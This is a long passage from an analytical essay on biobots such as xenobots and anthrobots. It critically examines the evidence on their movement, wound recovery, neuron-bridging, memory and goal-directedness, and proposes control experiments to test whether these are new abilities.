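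In a follow-up study, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) photographed 28 developing anthrobots every two days while they were in the gel. Sixteen never grew beyond a single cell, nine formed when separate balls merged, and three grew from one cell without merging. Most of the finished balls in this small sample therefore had several founding cells, although the team wrote in 2023 that each anthrobot begins as a single cell.

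In the same study, Gumuskaya and colleagues filmed 27 balls turning inside out. Twelve were already moving, probably because some of their cilia had reached the surface early. One of the twelve picked up a stray filament, which ended up inside it. The team calls this "collection behavior", but a ball that rearranges its surface while drifting could easily trap debris by accident.

### Paths and bodies

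The 2023 team filmed 197 anthrobots for five hours and divided the recordings into 30-second periods. Although the team had picked bots that could move, the bots were inactive in 56% of the periods. Software sorted the remaining periods by how straight and how circular the bot's path was.

| Path | Share of active periods | Chance that the next period is of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | 92.1% |
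| Straight ("linear") | 36% | 80.0% |
| Curved ("curvilinear") | 19% | 75.3% |
| Irregular ("eclectic") | 13% | 39.6% |

Anthrobots almost never switched directly between circles and straight lines. The chance per period was 0.3% for one switch and 0.2% for the reverse. Xenobots are similar, with a 95% chance of continuing to circle and a 67% chance of continuing straight. A circling anthrobot had a 92.1% chance of continuing to circle in the next period, but the periods are short. If each period depends only on the one before, as the team's model assumes, circling lasts about six minutes on average and straight movement about two and a half.

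The number of types is partly a matter of judgement. The software first found six groups, and the team merged them into four because some differed only slightly.

Next the team photographed 350 anthrobots in three dimensions and compared their size, shape and cilia. The software sorted them into three body types:

- Type 1 (125 bots) is small and round, with cilia spread evenly over it.
- Type 2 (24 bots) is the largest and most irregular, with the most cilia, spread over the whole body.
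- Type 3 (201 bots) is in between in size, with its cilia concentrated on one side.

The team knew the paths of 28 of these bots. About 85% of the straight swimmers had type 2 bodies, 88% of the circlers had type 3, and none of the 28 was a type 1. This pattern makes mechanical sense. Cilia spread evenly over a small sphere push in all directions, so their forces largely cancel out, while uneven pushing sends a bot in circles, as with xenobots. The paper gives contradictory figures for the bots that never moved. According to the results, 62% were type 1 and the rest were type 2, but according to the methods section, none were type 2.

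The team also expected straight swimmers to have cilia that were especially symmetrical about the line of travel, but the evidence for this is weak. Circling bots were less symmetrical about their line of travel than about a line at right angles to it, but the difference was barely significant (P = 0.048). Straight swimmers showed the opposite difference, which could easily be chance (P = 0.11).

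### Building a path into a body

A correlation between bodies and paths does not show that one causes the other. Bhattaram, Golestan and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Washington University in St. Louis, went further in *AggreBots* by choosing the bodies' shapes. They put 500 human airway stem cells in a round-bottomed well, where the cells gathered into a ball overnight. They then joined two, three or four balls into a rod, triangle or diamond. They had to join the balls early because mature ones pushed each other away with their cilia.

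Shape alone had a limited effect on movement. Triangles and diamonds swam faster than single balls with the same number of cells, but rods did not. In most comparisons, the paths of all three shapes curved about as much as those of single balls.

Disabling some of the cilia had a larger effect. The group obtained cells from people with primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disorder of the cilia. These cells had mutations in the gene CCDC39, and their cilia did not beat. When the group joined balls of these cells to balls of healthy ones, the two kinds did not mix, so beating cilia covered about half, a third or two thirds of the surface, as planned. A rod with beating cilia on only one half moved more slowly and turned more tightly than a rod with beating cilia all over.

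The diamonds are the best test because the group could rearrange the parts without changing how many worked. With two working and two non-working balls, the diamond tended to travel in loops in one arrangement and mostly spun on the spot in a more symmetrical one. The position of the beating cilia must therefore have made the difference.

The group can control how these bots move only through their design, and nobody can yet steer one once it is swimming. Even that control is imperfect, because bots of the same design can move differently. Xi Ren, one of the paper's authors, told Carnegie Mellon University that movement matters for medicine because cells delivered into the body can easily get stuck. But the group has so far tested its designs only in watery liquid, not in anything as thick as mucus.

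These results make the movement of anthrobots seem less mysterious. They also fit the view of Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, who could not see why "clumps of cells with flailing cilia" should count as bots, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Tiny ‘Robots’ Made From Human Cells Show Wound-Healing Potential*.

### Recovering from a needle

Anthrobots can also recover from damage. In the 2025 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues stuck a hypodermic needle into 23 of them. Sixteen returned to their original round shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. Nearly all the recovery happened within 20 minutes, and the team saw no further improvement over the next two to three days.

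Gumuskaya and colleagues attribute this to "generic epithelial dynamics", the way sheets of lining tissue generally behave. The speed of the recovery supports this explanation. A ball of stretchy tissue tends to spring back when the needle comes out, whether or not anything in it detects that the shape is wrong.

Bots that the needle split in two also stayed in two pieces. If the cells had been working to restore the original body, we might expect the halves to rejoin. But they may have lost the ability to stick together, since anthrobots fuse with one another only in the first days after leaving the gel.

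A better test would injure irregularly shaped bots. A round bot that becomes round again could be returning to its earlier shape or just taking the default shape of a closed sheet of tissue. If an irregular bot regained its particular bumps, the default shape would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Younger cells?

The 2025 study also reported that forming an anthrobot makes cells younger by one measure. As people age, chemical tags called methyl groups appear and disappear at particular places on their DNA, and an epigenetic clock estimates age from the pattern. The team applied such a clock to cells from a 21-year-old donor before and after the cells became anthrobots. The paper's main text and figure caption give different average ages.

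| Sample | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Cells before forming anthrobots | 25 | 23.7 |
| Anthrobots at 10 days | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Anthrobots at 25 days | 20 | 20.0 |
| Flat airway tissue grown from the same cells | Not given | 25.7 |

The paper's headline figure of a 25% reduction comes from the numbers in the text, but the numbers in the caption give about 19%. Nothing in the paper explains the difference, so the safest summary is that the estimate fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

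Either way, more than half of the fall only cancels out an earlier rise, because the cells already looked 3 to 4 years older than their donor before they formed anthrobots. Compared with the donor's real age, the 10-day anthrobots looked about 2 years younger, and the 25-day ones only 1 year younger. All the cells came from one young person, so we don't know whether cells from an elderly donor would change the same way.

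The flat tissue is a useful control because it suggests that turning into mature airway tissue does not lower the estimate by itself. But anthrobots differ from flat tissue in several ways, including their time in the gel and their three-dimensional shape. Gumuskaya and colleagues mention earlier evidence that growing cells in three dimensions can reduce signs of ageing. Testing airway balls of the same age whose cilia still faced inward would show whether becoming an anthrobot lowers the estimate further.

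### The neuron experiment

For the neuron experiment, the 2023 team grew a single layer of human neurons from stem cells and scraped a channel through it. They crowded freshly made anthrobots together in a dish to fuse them into larger clumps, which the team called superbots. A researcher placed each superbot across the channel so that it touched the neurons on both sides.

The team did this ten times. Five of the superbots stayed attached to both sides for the full three days, and neurons grew across the gap under all five. The rest of the channel stayed largely open. The open parts were in the same dish and received the same care, so the neurons probably would not have closed the gap on their own.

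Five out of ten is a fairer description of the result than five out of five. New growth may have helped hold some of the bridges in place, and if so, counting only the attached ones makes the method look more reliable than it is.

To measure the regrowth, the team stained the neurons and calculated how much of each area they covered. Coverage under the bridges was higher than in the channel next to them (P = 0.006) or further away (P = 0.005). It did not differ significantly from coverage in the undamaged layer (P = 0.37), which Gumuskaya and colleagues describe as full recovery. With only five bridges, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Coverage also measures only where the neurons are, not whether they carry signals across the gap.

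The team's only control was a piece of agarose, an inert gel, left on scratched neurons for four days. The gap did not close, so an object resting on the neurons isn't enough to close it. But unlike a superbot, agarose isn't alive, secretes nothing, and has no cilia, and cells hardly stick to it.

Ann Rajnicek of the University of Aberdeen raised this problem when the results first appeared as a preprint. She asked whether anthrobots were any better than bridges of other biological or engineered materials, and whether the effect was purely physical or came from some special environment that the anthrobots created (Wong 2022, *Living robots made from human cells may induce neuron healing*). Gumuskaya and colleagues agree that they do not know the cause.

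### Finding the cause

Superbots might help by secreting something, by giving the neurons a surface to grow along, or by moving liquid with their cilia. Different controls could distinguish between these explanations.

To test whether superbots act by secreting something, a researcher could add liquid in which they had been living to scratched neurons, or hold the superbots just above the scratch behind a membrane that lets molecules through but prevents contact. If the gap closed in either case, a secreted substance would be enough. The existing results count somewhat against a substance that spreads far, because the channel right next to each bridge did not fill in. A secreted substance could still act over a very short distance, or work only where neurons also have something to grow along.

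To test the physical explanation, researchers could kill superbots with a chemical that preserves their shape and surface, wash out the chemical, and lay the superbots across the gap. If dead superbots worked as well as living ones, neither secretion nor beating cilia would be necessary. Testing bridges made of an artificial material that neurons can grip would answer Rajnicek's question more directly.

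The effect of the cilia is harder to isolate, since a drug that stops them might also affect the neurons. Superbots made from the mutated cells that Bhattaram and colleagues used would be alive and able to secrete substances, but their cilia would not beat. But those cells come from different people than the healthy ones and may differ in other ways.

*Loss-of-function variants in ODAD1 disrupt ODA docking and induce actin cytoskeletal remodeling* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It describes airway organoids with outward-facing cilia, grown from the cells of patients with a faulty copy of another cilia gene. Adding a working copy restored the cilia's movement. Bridges made from one patient's cells, with and without the working gene, would differ mainly in whether their cilia beat properly.

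No other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the neuron experiment. In the closest work from 2026, *Recapitulating apicobasal tissue polarity in extracellular matrix-incorporated airway organoids*, Gong, Bhattaram and colleagues from the AggreBots group use similar balls to study how airway lining interacts with the material around it. An independent repeat would be especially valuable because Astonishing Labs, a company Levin co-founded, partly funded the 2023 study.

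### Placed at the wound

Even if other laboratories confirm the result, it won't show that anthrobots look for wounds, because researchers chose the sites and put the superbots there by hand. Some later descriptions obscure this. Bhattaram and colleagues, for example, credit the 2023 anthrobots with "zeroing in on damaged tissue", which the experiment did not test.

The 2023 team filmed single anthrobots moving along scratches, but again they put the bots in the scratch first. They also excluded three of the 20 usable recordings because the bot never touched the edge, leaving 17. Bots that turned more or moved faster tended to have more of their body in contact with the neurons.

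The team then measured how closely the bots followed the edge. They excluded bots that turned very little or a great deal, and those that often went backwards or in circles, which left 13. Of these, the bots with a moderate tendency to turn followed the edge best. As with xenobots in narrow channels, this need not involve any senses, because a slight, steady turn would keep bringing a bot back to the edge. We can't infer from the recordings how often anthrobots follow edges in general, because the team had removed many of those that didn't.

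The team chose living tissue over smooth artificial channels because it was more realistic, so they had no lifeless channel of the same shape for comparison. In a proper test, researchers would release anthrobots well away from a scratch and count how many reached it and stayed. They would repeat the count with a lifeless groove of the same shape, and with bots whose cilia do not beat, to see how many arrive by drifting. If anthrobots can detect damaged neurons, more of them should gather at the scratch than at the groove.

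## Do biobots pursue goals or only move?

Xenobots change how they swim when their dish vibrates or when they meet certain chemicals, and the chemicals appear to leave lasting changes in their cells. But no published experiment shows a biobot steering towards something, or finding another way around when an experimenter blocks it. Closing a wound comes closest to pursuing a goal, although the tissue may only be doing what torn skin does anyway. Biobots may still have undiscovered goals, because researchers have not reported most of the tests that could reveal them.

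### Responding to vibration

Pai and colleagues tested xenobots with sound because they had found genes linked to hearing and touch in their gene comparison. In a first survey, xenobots changed how they moved at frequencies between 50 and 300 hertz. The team chose 300 hertz for the main experiment because it had the strongest effect, and reduced the vibration until the liquid in the dish no longer visibly moved. They filmed each bot for ten minutes each before, during and after the vibration.

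Before the vibration, the seven mature xenobots mostly rotated. During it, they moved in straighter lines or arcs, and their peak speed rose (P < 0.01). Afterwards they went back to rotating, so the change in movement is unlikely to be explained by damage or by the slow rise and fall in activity that Le and colleagues found in undisturbed xenobots.

The experiment had two controls. Nine one-day-old xenobots, about as large and heavy as the mature ones but without cilia yet, stayed where they were, so the vibration was not simply pushing the bots along. Five embryos of the same age as the mature bots kept gliding as before, which Pai and colleagues take as evidence that vibration does not change how cilia work in general.

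The second control is weaker than it looks. Embryos of that age can also swim with their muscles, so the team gave them tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks responses to sensation but leaves the cilia beating. The team describes giving it only to the embryos, so they may have ignored the vibration because of the drug rather than because they lack an ability that xenobots have. Testing xenobots under tricaine, or testing younger embryos that cannot yet use their muscles, would help settle this.

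The explanation could also be mechanical. A ball spinning on the bottom of a dish might start to travel if vibration loosened its contact with the bottom. The one-day-old bots could not reveal this effect because they had no cilia to move them. Embryos may not reveal it either, because they are long and rest on the dish differently from a ball. If the cells do sense vibration, a drug that blocks touch-sensitive channels without slowing the cilia should stop the response. Pai and colleagues have not yet identified a mechanism.

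Even if xenobots sense vibration, the experiment doesn't show that they pursue a goal, because it measured how they moved and not whether they approached or avoided anything. Pai and colleagues compare them with coral larvae, which also swim with cilia and prefer to settle where they hear a healthy reef. To test whether vibration gives xenobots a similar destination, a researcher could put a source of vibration at one end of a long dish, see where the bots collect, then switch the vibration to the other end and check again.

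### Chemicals and memory

In March 2026, Pai, Traer and colleagues posted a preprint on memory in basal xenobots, which Cowing (2026) summarises in *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*. The team briefly exposed the bots to either an extract of frog embryo cells or ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. The two substances changed the bots' behaviour in different ways. The team then mapped the flow of water around four bots exposed to the extract and five exposed to ATP. The direction and speed of the flow and the strength of the thrust had changed, but the beating of the cilia had not.

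A bot can change course while its cilia beat as before, because its path depends on how the push is spread over its surface. Thicker mucus on one side might alter that spread, as might a slight change in the body's shape. The preprint's finding rules out the most obvious explanation, that the chemicals speed the cilia up or slow them down.

The evidence for memory is that each chemical caused distinct long-term changes in gene activity and cell physiology. Exposure also altered the patterns of calcium signals across the bot. So a researcher could, in principle, tell from a xenobot's cells which chemical it had been exposed to.

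How much these marks mean depends partly on how long they last, and "long-term" could mean hours or days. A mark that fades within an hour or two might only be a stress response. It also matters whether bots handled and rinsed the same way, but without ATP or the extract, end up with similar marks. ATP is a natural signal as well as a fuel. Fotowat and colleagues note that injured or inflamed tissue releases it, and that it can affect how cilia beat in other mucus-producing tissues. The embryo extract presumably contains the contents of broken cells, so both exposures might resemble nearby damage. But they left different marks, which suggests that the bots were not responding only to ATP in the extract.

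The earlier light-recording xenobots also stored a trace of the past, but they could not use it. To show that the new traces are more useful to a xenobot, an experimenter would have to expose it to the same chemical twice and find that the first exposure changed its response to the second. Researchers have run a similar test on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism covered in cilia. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes experiments in which *Stentor* cells became less likely to respond with each jolt. The cause appears to be chemical tags on their proteins, and when a cell divided, its daughters were also less responsive.

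*Stentor*, a single cell, can learn to ignore a jolt. This makes memory in xenobots more believable but less remarkable, because a ball of several thousand cells could store traces without any coordination among them. Ordinary body cells may store such traces all the time. According to *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, a neuron learns by turning patterns of chemicals over time into lasting internal changes, and other cells do the same with nutrients, hormones and signals from their neighbours. A useful control would be to expose separated skin cells to ATP and the extract. If they kept the same traces as a whole xenobot, individual cells would be storing the memory.

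Memory is also separate from having a goal. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a record of last week's temperatures. A tree's rings record past droughts, but the tree doesn't use that record to pursue a goal.

### Adding nerve cells

In most animals, nerves connect sensing to movement. Fotowat and colleagues gave xenobots nerve cells partly to see whether the cells would form such connections in a body that had never had a nervous system. The team placed clumps of nerve precursors inside the animal cap before it closed. The controls, called sham neurobots, received clumps of cells that had not been kept apart long enough to become nerve cells.

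The implanted precursors became neurons. Stains showed the two kinds of fibre that neurons use to send and receive signals, along with probable synapses, the junctions between neurons. Some fibres grew towards the cells on the surface, although no two neurobots had the same wiring. By day six, neurobots were larger than plain xenobots (P = 0.0007) and somewhat more elongated (P = 0.047). The shams were neither larger nor more elongated, so the difference was probably caused by the growth of neurons and not just by the extra cells.

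To see whether the neurons were active, the team built some neurobots with cells that glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, which happens when a neuron fires. Every neurobot they recorded showed activity. But the microscope could focus on only one layer at a time, and neurons moved out of view as a neurobot rolled. Flattened neurobots stayed in focus better but tended to move little. The team therefore could not connect patterns of nerve activity with movement.

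The evidence that neurons affect movement is indirect. Fotowat and colleagues compared films of 46 neurobots and 48 plain xenobots. The two groups did not differ significantly in distance travelled, average speed, average acceleration or how much of the dish they covered. Neurobots had a higher minimum speed (P = 0.037), meaning they stopped less. One of 47 neurobots was completely inactive, compared with six of the 48 plain xenobots (the paper gives both 46 and 47 as the number of neurobots). That difference is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if neurons had no effect.

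The team also scored how complicated each path was. They broke the bot's side-to-side and up-and-down movement into regular rhythms and counted the distinct ones. A steady circle scores one, a path like a spirograph drawing scores more, and a bot that doesn't move scores zero. Neurobots had higher scores than plain xenobots (P = 0.039), but there are several reasons to doubt that nerve signals were responsible:

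- Sham neurobots also scored higher than plain xenobots. The difference was not significant, but Fotowat and colleagues conclude from it that something other than nerve signals accounts for at least part of the effect.
- Inactive bots score zero, and most of them were plain xenobots. If the comparison included them, as it seems to, then part of the difference in complexity is really a difference in how many bots moved at all.
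- Neurobots with more nerve growth did not have significantly more complicated paths. A drug called zolmitriptan increased nerve growth but had no significant effect on any measure of movement.
- Neurobots with denser nerve fibres had fewer ciliated cells for their size. The AggreBots experiments showed that moving the working cilia around is enough to change a bot's path.

Boettner writes in *Toward autonomous self-organizing biological robots with a nervous system* that the nervous systems give the biobots complex movement patterns. This claim is too strong given the sham result.

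The team's last test used pentylenetetrazole (PTZ), a drug that causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for GABA, a chemical that usually quiets neurons. They filmed 16 neurobots and 16 plain xenobots in three dishes of ordinary solution, then in a dish containing PTZ. The paths of 14 of the plain xenobots became simpler, while the neurobots' paths showed no consistent change. Fotowat and colleagues write in one place that most of the neurobots' paths became more complicated, and in another that increases and decreases were equally likely. Either way, the two groups responded differently (P = 0.01).

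This is the best evidence that the neurons matter to movement, but it doesn't show how. Plain xenobots have no neurons, so PTZ must also act on skin. The team suspects it acts on the mucus cells, which have GABA receptors. Neurobots have a different mix of skin cells, which alone might change how they respond. Four of the 16 neurobots had also grown up in zolmitriptan, and the paths of three of those four became more complicated. To check the effect of handling, the team moved eight more bots of each kind to a fourth dish without PTZ and reported no significant difference between the groups. But the figure caption gives P = 0.01 for this comparison too, which would be significant, so one of them must be wrong.

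Fotowat and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, which would activate the neurons with light and track tiny beads in the water to see whether the flow from the cilia changes. Nobody has shown that nerves control the cilia on a tadpole's skin, so finding such control in a neurobot would be new. It still wouldn't show that the neurobot has a goal, because neurons can make movement more varied without directing it anywhere.

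### The behaviours one by one

The table applies the working definition of goal-directedness to each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Candidate end state | Reached from varied starts? | Disturbance corrected? | Simplest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | None that anyone has identified | Does not apply | No evidence | Cilia push unevenly, and the body's shape sets the path |
| Gathering particles | Particles in piles | Yes, from scattered particles | Not tested | Bots bump into particles and leave them against others |
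| Piling loose cells | Piles that become new xenobots | Yes, at several cell densities | Not tested | The same bumping, with cells that stick together |
| Closing wounds | A closed surface | Yes, for several kinds of cut | Yes, but perhaps only as a spring corrects a stretch | Torn skin contracts and its edges stick |
| Bridging a neuron gap | Neurons on both sides joined | No, researchers placed every bridge | Not tested | Neurons grow along a living surface, or respond to something it secretes |
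| Reacting to vibration | None that anyone has identified | Does not apply | Not tested | Vibration alters the cells or the ball's contact with the dish |
| Reacting to chemicals | Being nearer to or further from the source | Not tested | Not tested | The chemical changes where the push comes from |

Three behaviours in the table reach an end state from varied starting points, but so does a marble rolling in a bowl. Evidence of how the biobots respond to disturbance could distinguish their behaviour from the marble's, but that column of the table is mostly empty.

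An end state can also be a goal of the people who built the bots. For the 2021 swarms, the Vermont team ran simulations under hundreds of thousands of random conditions to find the xenobots that worked together best at gathering debris, according to the University of Vermont's *Scientists Create Next Generation Living Robots*. The researchers chose that target, and a swarm can meet it without anything in the bots tracking how much debris remains, just as a sieve sorts gravel by size without measuring it.

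Wound healing is the hardest case for deciding whether biobots pursue goals or only move. According to the 2021 announcement, reprinted by Innovation Toronto, every injured xenobot eventually closed its wound, regained its shape and went back to what it had been doing. If any response to damage counts as correcting course, then xenobots do correct course.

A stricter test would check whether the tissue can close a wound in more than one way, as an overheated animal can cool down in several ways. A researcher could use a drug to stop the edges of a wound from contracting, then see whether the cells close the gap in some other way, such as crawling across it. If they did, it would be harder to compare the tissue to a spring. Even then, the goal might only be a sealed surface. Showing that a xenobot aims at a particular body shape would require the same test as for anthrobots, in which an irregular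 bot would have to regain its own irregular shape.

### Do xenobots try to make piles of cells?

Piling up loose cells looks more purposeful than anything else biobots do, because it produces more xenobots. Levin describes it in purposeful terms in IAI TV's *Michael Levin*, where he says xenobots run around, individually and as a group, to collect loose skin cells.

The 2021 control dishes show that xenobots cause the piles, but not that they move as they do in order to make piles, or in order to replicate. The simulation by Kriegman and colleagues undermines both of these further claims, because bots that pushed at random and sensed nothing still produced offspring.

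Random pushing can gather loose cells into piles because cells that stick together rarely separate. A bot that hits a loose cell may push it anywhere. If the cell lands in open water, the next collision moves it again, but if it touches another cell, it usually stays there. Loose cells therefore become fewer and piles larger from almost any starting arrangement. An observer who saw only the beginning and the end might think that the bots had been working towards this result.

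Xenobots also heap up dye particles, which will never become xenobots. We would expect this if they pushed blindly, whereas a bot trying to replicate would do better to leave the dye alone. But this doesn't prove that xenobots lack the goal of replicating, just as we don't conclude that geese have no interest in eggs because they retrieve wooden ones that have rolled out of the nest. Real xenobots might also use senses that the simulated ones lacked, since the simulation shows only that they don't need those senses.

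A better experiment would interfere with the cells and look for a change in the bots' behavior. The simplest version gives each xenobot a choice between two chambers. A researcher puts one xenobot at a time in a small central chamber with an identical opening on each side. One opening leads to loose frog cells and the other to inert beads of the same size and density, and the researcher swaps the sides at random between trials. Bots that can't tell the cells from the beads should enter each side about equally often. With 20 such bots, a split of at least 15 to 5 in either direction would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

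The researcher should record which chamber the bot enters first, not where it spends most of its time. Loose cells are sticky and may slow a bot down, so a bot that cannot sense them could still linger among them. Bots whose paths naturally curve may also favour the left or the right, so the researcher has to swap the sides.

If the bots did choose the cells, the next step would be to move, block and remove them:

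- **Move the cells.** Once a bot has set off towards the cells, the researcher exchanges the contents of the two chambers. A bot that is tracking the cells should turn round more often than one whose chambers the researcher disturbs in the same way without exchanging anything.
- **Block the way.** The researcher puts a clear wall in front of the cells, with a gap at the far end, so that the bot must first move away from them. Blind bots will sometimes find the gap as well, so the comparison is with the same wall and no cells behind it.
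- **Remove the cells.** With the cells gone and the water replaced, a bot that was following a chemical trail should go back to its usual wandering. If it keeps heading for the same chamber, it was probably following the wall or a current.

Passing these tests would show that xenobots seek out loose cells, but not that they are trying to replicate. A bot trying to produce offspring should treat a pile of 30 cells, which is too small to become a swimmer, differently from a pile of 200, which is large enough. Bots are more likely to bump into the larger pile, so the researcher would again need inert piles of both sizes for comparison. The bots would have to add more cells to the small pile than their collisions with the inert piles predict.

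I don't expect xenobots to pass this last test, given how little is known about their senses. But the first test needs only a divided dish, a camera and frog cells, all of which these laboratories already have.

### Is it useful to talk about goals anyway?

Levin thinks we can use the word "goal" before settling what a goal is. In *Mind Everywhere*, he argues that we should use experiments to decide how much agency to attribute to a system, and that the right description is the one that best lets us predict and control the system. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* applies a similar idea to xenobots. It treats their capacity to learn as unknown, and proposes behavioural experiments that would place any new life form on a scale.

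For Levin, the benefit is practical. He told IAI TV that his team looks for ways to communicate anatomical goals to groups of cells, because nobody knows how to direct each cell individually. He pointed to animal experiments in which researchers made extra organs form, turned tumours back into normal tissue, regrew limbs and repaired severe birth defects. If a simple signal can make cells start building a whole organ, thinking about what they are building may well be more useful than following every molecule.

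However, the cells in those examples normally build a particular anatomy, and no one has demonstrated a comparable target in xenobots. So far, thinking about goals has given researchers little control over biobots. Bhattaram and colleagues changed their bots' paths mechanically, by choosing where the working cilia went. Pai and colleagues tried sound because of a list of active genes, not because they thought xenobots wanted something. Levin could fairly reply that people convinced that xenobots are only balls of skin would never have tested them with sound.

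Sceptics hold that simple responses and the mechanics of skin explain everything biobots do. Kriegman's simulated motors, which sense nothing, and Blackiston's comparison of biobots with windup toys both support this view. Sceptics often add that any sensing will turn out to be mere taxis, movement towards or away from a stimulus, as when a bacterium swims towards sugar.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar changes direction more often when the sugar is getting scarcer, so it can reach the source from many starting points and recover if knocked off course. Under the working definition, this counts as having a goal, though a very simple one. If xenobots turned out to have taxis, that would be the first good evidence that they steer towards anything. The experiments so far show only a change in how they move. Biologists call such a change kinesis when the stimulus affects speed or turning but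 gives no direction. Woodlice, for example, slow down in damp places and so gather there without heading for them.

Levin's standard is reasonable, provided that predictions based on goals are compared with predictions made without them. Saying that a marble wants to reach the bottom of a bowl predicts where it will stop, but we can predict that from gravity too, along with how long it will take. For xenobots, the comparison would be with a simulation of bots that have no senses, built from the measured shape and cilia of each real bot. Before the chamber experiments began, one group could use the simulation to predict which openings the bots would enter and how they would behave at the wall, while another group made its predictions by assuming that the bots were trying to reach the cells.

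## Are these abilities new, or old cell abilities in a new setting?

Most of what biobots do relies on abilities their cells already had. Frog skin and human airway lining grow cilia, hold together and close wounds, and biologists had made ciliated balls from both tissues before the name "biobot" was used for them. The free-swimming body is new to frogs and humans, and some of its effects on other cells may be new too. Thousands of genes become more or less active in biobots, but this doesn't necessarily show a deeper change. The main comparisons were with whole embryos for xenobots and with immature cells for anthrobots, and ordinary skin and airway tissue would differ from those too.

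### Ciliated balls before biobots

Pai and colleagues cite a 1999 methods chapter on the "animal cap assay", so the technique was common enough by then to have a name. Biologists still compare treated caps with untreated ones, as in *Signalling through RXRβ and its agonist, bexarotene, promotes neuron formation*. Untreated caps turn into skin, so a basal xenobot is essentially the untreated control from this experiment, kept long enough to start swimming.

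Biologists have also used caps to study the skin itself. *The Xenopus animal cap transcriptome* (Angerilli, Smialowski and Rupp, 2018) measured RNA at three stages in caps from a related frog, *Xenopus tropicalis*, and describes the caps as turning "autonomously into a ciliated epidermis". *A single-cell, time-resolved profiling of Xenopus mucociliary epithelium* followed the same tissue's development cell by cell. Pai and colleagues accept that both studies cover the change from animal cap to basal xenobot, but they aimed to look for changes beyond the formation of skin.

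Even the growth of skin on a pile of loose cells has a precedent. *Tissue mechanics drives regeneration of a mucociliated epidermis* reports that clumps of frog embryo cells grew a new outer layer within 24 hours, with ciliated cells and mucus cells much like the skin of an embryo of similar age. The piles that replicating xenobots leave behind develop similarly.

The human precedents are more recent. Gumuskaya and colleagues cite three other protocols for cilia-out airway balls, all from 2022, the year before anthrobots appeared. One grows the balls in a collagen gel for two weeks, then moves them to fresh gel for another two weeks and adds two signalling proteins that bring the cilia to the outside. The others pack cells together in small wells, which makes the balls more regular in size. Xi Ren, who later worked on AggreBots, helped develop one of the small-well methods. The anthrobot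 method takes about 20 days, compared with 28 for the collagen method.

In their 2025 paper, Gumuskaya and colleagues write that all these approaches can produce ciliated balls that move by themselves. They distinguish anthrobots from organoids mainly by purpose. An organoid should resemble the natural organ, whereas researchers make biobots to explore forms and behaviours that have not evolved. By that standard, the same ball could be either, depending on the researchers' purpose. Fotowat and colleagues describe their plain xenobots as organoids before adopting the name "biobot".

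### The case for novelty

An ability can be new even if the parts that produce it are old. Flight was new when the ancestors of bats evolved it, even though their wings were modified forelimbs. If anything made from existing parts counted as old, evolution would have produced almost nothing new.

The case for novelty therefore rests on the free-swimming body, which occurs at no stage of frog or human life, and on what it does. Anthrobots, for example, help neurons grow across a gap, which airway lining is not known to do. Gumuskaya and colleagues consider this highly surprising in cells that normally stay in one place.

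The swimming is less surprising because the cilia that push mucus along the fixed lining of an airway will also push a loose ball of that lining through liquid.

The effect on neurons is a better candidate for a new ability, because the mechanics of a ciliated ball give us no reason to expect it. But airway tissue in general may have this effect. The 2023 team compared its bridges only with an inert gel. To test this, researchers could lay a strip of ordinary flat airway tissue across the scratch, or a ball with its cilia still on the inside. If these worked equally well, the repair would not depend on the anthrobot's unusual form.

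### By-products and borrowed traits

Biologists call a trait a spandrel if it is a by-product of something else. The thump of a heart is one example. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word from architecture in 1979. When a builder sets a dome on four arches, tapering triangular spaces form between the arches, whether or not anyone wants them.

An exaptation is a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and later acquired a new one. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly.

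A xenobot's swimming is closer to a spandrel, a by-product of traits that evolved for other reasons. Exaptation normally requires the new use to help an organism survive or reproduce, and swimming doesn't help a xenobot produce descendants that inherit its traits. But young tadpoles glide on their cilia and may benefit from it, in which case only swimming as a ball would be the by-product. If doctors someday used anthrobots to repair nerves, they would be using a by-product, as they already do when they listen to a heartbeat. That medical use would not give anthrobots an evolutionary history.

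Neither term covers abilities that selection favoured because they work in many different situations. Frog skin, for instance, evolved to close unpredictable wounds, so it can also close one made with forceps. A biobot's response to an unfamiliar situation may therefore come from an old, general ability. It is hard to tell such an ability from a new one by watching a biobot move, which is one reason to look at its genes.

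### Which genes change in xenobots

Pai and colleagues compared gene activity in three pools of 50 xenobots and three pools of 10 whole embryos. They estimate that ectoderm, the outer layer that includes the skin, makes up about a tenth of an embryo. A gene active only in that layer would therefore look about ten times as active in a xenobot, even if no cell had changed its behavior. That is well above the fourfold difference the team required, so they had to filter the results.

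| Step | Transcripts left |
|---|---|
| Keep those much more abundant in xenobots | 1,962 |
| Remove genes active in immature skin cells | 1,742 |
| Identify unknown genes where possible, and drop the rest along with duplicates | 1,078 |
| Remove genes active in ciliated, mucus and salt-regulating cells | 795 |
| Keep those with a human equivalent | 537 |

Much of the reduction comes from genes that the team could not identify or match, so 537 is not a precise count of the genes that changed.

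Genes for building cilia remained on the list despite the filtering, possibly because xenobots have more than twice as many ciliated cells per unit area as embryos do. A change in one ordinary cell type can affect many genes. *Coordinated genomic control of ciliogenesis and cell movement by RFX2* identifies 911 genes directly controlled by a single regulator of cilia.

A fairer comparison would use skin from tadpoles of the same age as the xenobots. This is feasible because *Xenopus embryonic epidermis as a mucociliary cellular ecosystem* compared isolated tadpole skin with caps and whole embryos, though only for genes related to sex hormones and skin formation. Any gene more active in xenobots than in that skin would be much better evidence of an unusual state.

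The results suggest that xenobot cells remain skin cells. Pai and colleagues found none of the main genes that form muscle, gut and the body axes in their final list, so the cells do not seem to be rebuilding the missing parts of a frog.

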